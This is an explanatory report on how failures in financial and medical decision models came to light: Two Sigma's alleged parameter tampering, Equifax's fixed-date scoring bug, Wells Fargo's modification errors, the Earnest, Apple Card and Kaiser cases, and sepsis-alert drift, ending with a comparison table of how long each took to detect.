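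Some funds gained more than $400 million from the altered models, and others lost about $165 million. A reviewer who looked only at total returns would have missed the problem, because clients were more than $235 million better off overall. The clients who lost money had not agreed to subsidise the others, and all the clients had carried risks that the firm had not approved.

Stempel reports that the first sign of the scheme came in 2023, when employees noticed that Wu's models agreed with other models more closely than expected. This did not prove tampering, since honest models can also come to agree when markets change. The firm found the changes when it began checking the database of parameters. Prosecutors allege that Wu then made more unauthorised changes to conceal the earlier ones. An investigator who had not already copied the database might have lost the evidence.

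Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The settlement also covered a breach of whistleblower rules. The firm dismissed Wu in 2024 and cancelled $8 million of his performance grants, but by September 2025 it had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

That month, prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and the SEC filed a civil case. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive, and there appears to have been no arrest, plea or verdict since. Wu had disputed the firm's account well before the charges. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he asked a New York court to make the firm identify who had talked to investors and journalists about him, and said he intended to sue for defamation. The allegations against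 him remain unproven, but the SEC's criticism of the firm depends less on them, because leaving live parameters open to unreviewed edits would have been a weakness even if nobody had exploited it.

### A fixed date in Equifax's credit scores

Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, sells lenders credit scores and *attributes*. Attributes are facts calculated from a person's credit file, such as whether they have ever been 60 days late on a card. Many attributes depend on the date, and Equifax's system was meant to calculate them as of the day of the request. US law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible.

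On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that runs scoring models. From then on, some models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which describes the change as "test code" introduced into a live system. Suppose a scorecard awards extra points once 24 months have passed since a borrower's last late payment. If the borrower was last late 25 months ago but the software counts to a date two months in the past, it calculates 23 months and wrongly withholds the points, even though the formula and the credit file are both correct.

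Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change. It fixed the fault partly on 6 April and fully on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). Lenders and borrowers waited much longer for an explanation. Disclosures began in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors. The newspaper made the problem public on 2 August, and Equifax then confirmed it.

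The decisive evidence came from a form of replay, in which Equifax compared the scores it had sold with the scores its corrected system would have produced (*Class Settlement Agreement and Release*, 2026). The comparison established the cause of the damage and showed that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

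Other counts differ because they cover different groups of people. A later class action covers about four million people because it includes everyone for whom Equifax reported an incorrect score or attribute to a third party, however small the error. Pennsylvania's count of about 51,000 residents with lowered scores covers only people seeking credit, and leaves out an unknown number whose scores a company had requested through "soft" enquiries, which do not appear on credit reports. All of these figures rest on Equifax's own analysis, so an outsider would want to know which transactions it covered before relying on them.

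A lender that bought the scores would have had trouble finding the fault. A source quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* said Equifax had told resellers that about 88% of the mortgage scores from the affected server were correct. Fewer than 9% had changed by 10 points or less, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. If the imaginary lender had used these scores and the errors had moved 2% of its applicants from one of its five risk bands into the next, the population stability index would have been about 0.004, far below the customary threshold of 0.1.

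Replaying the lender's decisions would not have revealed the fault in Equifax's scores, because the logged scores would have led to the same decisions again. Checking the debts in the lender's log against the bureau's records would not have revealed it either because, according to Equifax, the fault did not affect the information in the credit reports. The lender would have needed to buy new scores for old applications, calculated as of the original dates. Equifax could have found the fault much more cheaply by scoring one unchanged test file on two consecutive days and checking that every date-based attribute had aged by a day.

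Another coding error that March duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up, Equifax discovered 10,000 more duplicates, some possibly dating back to January 2020. Fixing code does not fix the data it has already stored, so an auditor should check both before closing a case.

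Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that lowered their customers' rates to what a correct score would have earned. Dozens did so, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *Equifax Settlement in New York Raises Concerns Over Credit Score Accuracy*. The company paid $725,000 to settle with New York and $485,000 to settle with Pennsylvania. A $15 million federal penalty in January 2025 covered both the scoring error and Equifax's handling of customers' disputes.

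A federal court gave preliminary approval to Equifax's $100 million class settlement on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The settlement would pay $25 a person before legal fees if all four million people claimed. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026), Equifax acknowledges the coding issue and its dates but denies violating the law.

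The state settlements also require Equifax to change its procedures. The Pennsylvania agreement requires a review of development and testing before Equifax releases any change that could lower credit scores. Equifax must also teach developers to keep test systems separate from live ones. New York requires the company to review customers' incident reports at least weekly. Lenders that see many scores from different bureaus may notice an odd one before the bureau does, so reading these reports is an easy way to get early warnings.

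### Wrong refusals of mortgage help at Wells Fargo

The fault at Wells Fargo affected far fewer people but lasted far longer. The bank used an underwriting tool to decide which struggling homeowners qualified for a loan modification, which eases repayment terms and could save them from losing their homes. The tool was meant to apply the requirements of government housing programmes, but it miscalculated foreclosure lawyers' fees, one of its inputs, so some homeowners who met the requirements appeared not to.

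In a quarterly report in August 2018, the bank told investors that the error had affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, when it corrected the tool. An internal review had found that the bank wrongly denied about 625 customers a modification or failed to offer them one, and then foreclosed on about 400 of them. Three months later, after a wider review found related errors, the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, and extended the period to April 2018.

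Over those eight years, the errors produced about nine wrong refusals a month. If the bank made 10,000 such decisions monthly, a random sample of 300 would have had only about a 24% chance of including at least one. A sample of refusals close to the limit would have been more likely to include one. Replaying the decisions through the approved tool would have found nothing, because the mistake was in the tool. Recalculating the fees and then working out which refusals depended on them established the cause.

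In 2015 the bank fixed the error it knew about, but the wider review raised the count of affected customers by about 245, or roughly 40%. After finding one mistake in a formula, an auditor should therefore rerun the corrected calculation and also check the neighbouring ones.

Wells Fargo at first set aside $8 million for the customers it had identified. In December 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the CFPB that also covered car loans and bank accounts and included nearly $200 million in compensation for mortgage customers. The CFPB found thousands of improper refusals over at least seven years, caused by a broader set of failures than the fee error, and found that the bank had known of the problem for years before dealing with it. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied these findings, but it had already acknowledged the fee error and the foreclosures in reports to investors.

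### Alleged bias at Earnest

The Massachusetts Attorney General's case against the student lender Earnest included a green card rule that was part of the lender's written policy until June 2023, and unapproved overrides that allegedly broke the policy until 2018.

The Attorney General also objected to the use of the *cohort default rate*, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and repayment record could receive different scores because of where they had studied. The Attorney General alleged that this input led to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. She also alleged that the company had trained models on its underwriters' earlier discretionary decisions, which could carry any inconsistency in those decisions into the automated system.

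The state's investigation of Earnest brought three allegations to light, each based on different evidence. An investigator could find the green card requirement by reading the rules, but had to compare the rules with what underwriters did to find the unauthorised overrides. Neither exercise would reveal the effect of the college input, because the system used the input as designed, so an investigator had to compare results between groups. An auditor who only replayed Earnest's decisions could have missed both the green card requirement and the effect of the college input.

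In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models for unfair effects, and report to the Attorney General on its compliance. It denies the allegations. The case settled, so no court examined how large the differences between groups were or whether the company could have justified the college input as a predictor of default.

### The Apple Card complaint

The best-known accusation of bias in a credit model did not lead to a finding of discrimination. The Apple Card launched in the US in August 2019, and the policy of its issuer, Goldman Sachs, prohibited the use of sex in credit decisions. That November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers described similar experiences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened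 an inquiry.

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. It had analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. Investigators also reviewed individual complaints, and Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, could explain those decisions by factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

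Many of the couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each applicant individually. A person who had spent for years as an authorised user on a spouse's card might have a much thinner credit record than the spouse who held the account. The difference in limits was real and the complaint was a sensible reason to investigate, but an auditor could not infer the cause of the difference from the complaint.

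The Department took no enforcement action over discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and the clarity of its explanations. Its conclusion is fairly strong evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with comparable credit records, but weaker evidence on whether relying on those records disadvantages women. If wives are more often authorised users and husbands more often account holders, comparing people with similar records leaves out the effect of that difference.

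### Diagnoses added after the visit

The most fully documented recent case of an outsider exploiting a decision model involves Medicare, the US public health insurance program, which uses a statistical model to pay private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. Insurers are supposed to report only diagnoses that a clinician dealt with during a visit, so that the payments reflect the care their members need.

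The US Department of Justice alleged that between 2009 and 2018, affiliates of the health company Kaiser Permanente searched patients' old records for diagnoses that would increase what they were paid. The affiliates then allegedly pressed doctors to add these diagnoses to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later, even if the doctor had not considered the condition at the time. The company allegedly set targets for these additions and linked bonuses to the targets.

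Medicare's payment model applied its formula correctly to the diagnoses it received, so there was no software fault, and rerunning its calculations would have produced the same payments. A rise in diagnoses could also have had an innocent explanation, a problem Chang and colleagues tried to reduce by ranking insurers. People inside the organisation noticed the practice, and one of them, a former employee who had worked on medical coding, filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2013.

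The most useful evidence was in the records. An addition written a year after a visit is dated, so an investigator can compare it with the original note to see whether the doctor dealt with the condition at the visit. Messages urging doctors to add diagnoses help distinguish a deliberate practice from scattered mistakes. The equivalent evidence for the imaginary lender would be an income figure that a broker edited after the first refusal, and the broker's emails about it.

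The affiliates agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million, of which two whistleblowers received $95 million. The settlement did not determine liability, and the company denied wrongdoing. The size of the payment suggests the government had a serious case, but it does not show how many of the added diagnoses were false, since a patient may well have had a condition that the doctor failed to discuss.

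### A sepsis model in the first weeks of the pandemic

Drift seldom leads to a lawsuit, so the clearest records of it come from hospitals, which publish more about their models than lenders do. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warnings were meant to direct staff to the few patients who most needed attention.

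When COVID-19 arrived in spring 2020, many more patients had fevers and other signs that the model associated with sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, although nobody had changed the software or tried to influence it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

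Michigan's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020, within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. The following year, the committee's chair co-wrote a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* explaining that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a change that would count as concept shift.

The alert counts alone cannot prove that explanation. Hospitals had also postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, so part of the rise may have been covariate shift and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The diagnosis was convincing because clinicians knew that the new disease causes fever without bacterial sepsis. The committee could act before separating the two effects, because staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them whatever the cause.

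### How quickly the failures came to light

The cases below come from the public record, which contains only failures that somebody found, mostly ones that led to large payments or public complaints. Faults that a monitor catches within an hour rarely reach a regulator, so published cases make monitoring look less effective than it is. Undiscovered tampering has no detection time, and leaving it out makes the published times look too short. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so an average of the times below would not predict how long the next failure will last.

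Two Sigma, Equifax, Wells Fargo, Earnest and the Kaiser affiliates all settled without admitting liability, so the settlements are not tested findings either. A company may settle to avoid the expense of a trial it could have won. Some of the facts are still well established, since Equifax acknowledges its coding error and Wells Fargo counted its own wrongful refusals. The claims about bias at Earnest and intent at Kaiser are less certain because they depend on inferences that the companies dispute.

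In most of these cases, the evidence that first revealed a problem did not identify its cause. Staff at Two Sigma noticed that forecasts were too similar, but needed the stored parameters to explain why. The Apple Card complaints suggested sex discrimination, but the applicants' credit records suggested other explanations. The decisive evidence usually came from inside the organisation, so an outsider with only a model's answers could have raised many of the same suspicions but confirmed or ruled out few of them.

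| Case | Time from start to detection | First sign | Decisive evidence | Status of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma, tampering | Up to 21 months | Forecasts too similar | Stored parameters | Firm settled; charges against the modeller unproven |
| Equifax, implementation fault | 5 days; fixed after 22 | Unexpected scores | Scores recalculated after the fix | Error acknowledged, liability denied |
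| Wells Fargo, implementation fault | More than 5 years; related errors up to 8 | Internal review | Recalculated fees and refusals | Error acknowledged; settled |
| Earnest, alleged bias | Years | State investigation | Written rules, staff practice and group results | Settled; allegations denied |
| Apple Card, suspected bias | About 3 months to the complaint; 16 more to the report | Customers' complaints | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants and individual decisions | Regulator found no unlawful discrimination |
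| Kaiser affiliates, alleged exploitation | About 4 years to the first lawsuit | Employees' concerns | Dated additions to medical records and internal messages | Settled; wrongdoing denied |
| Sepsis model, drift | Weeks | Too many alerts | Alert counts and medical knowledge | Hospital's own conclusion; share due to sicker patients unclear |
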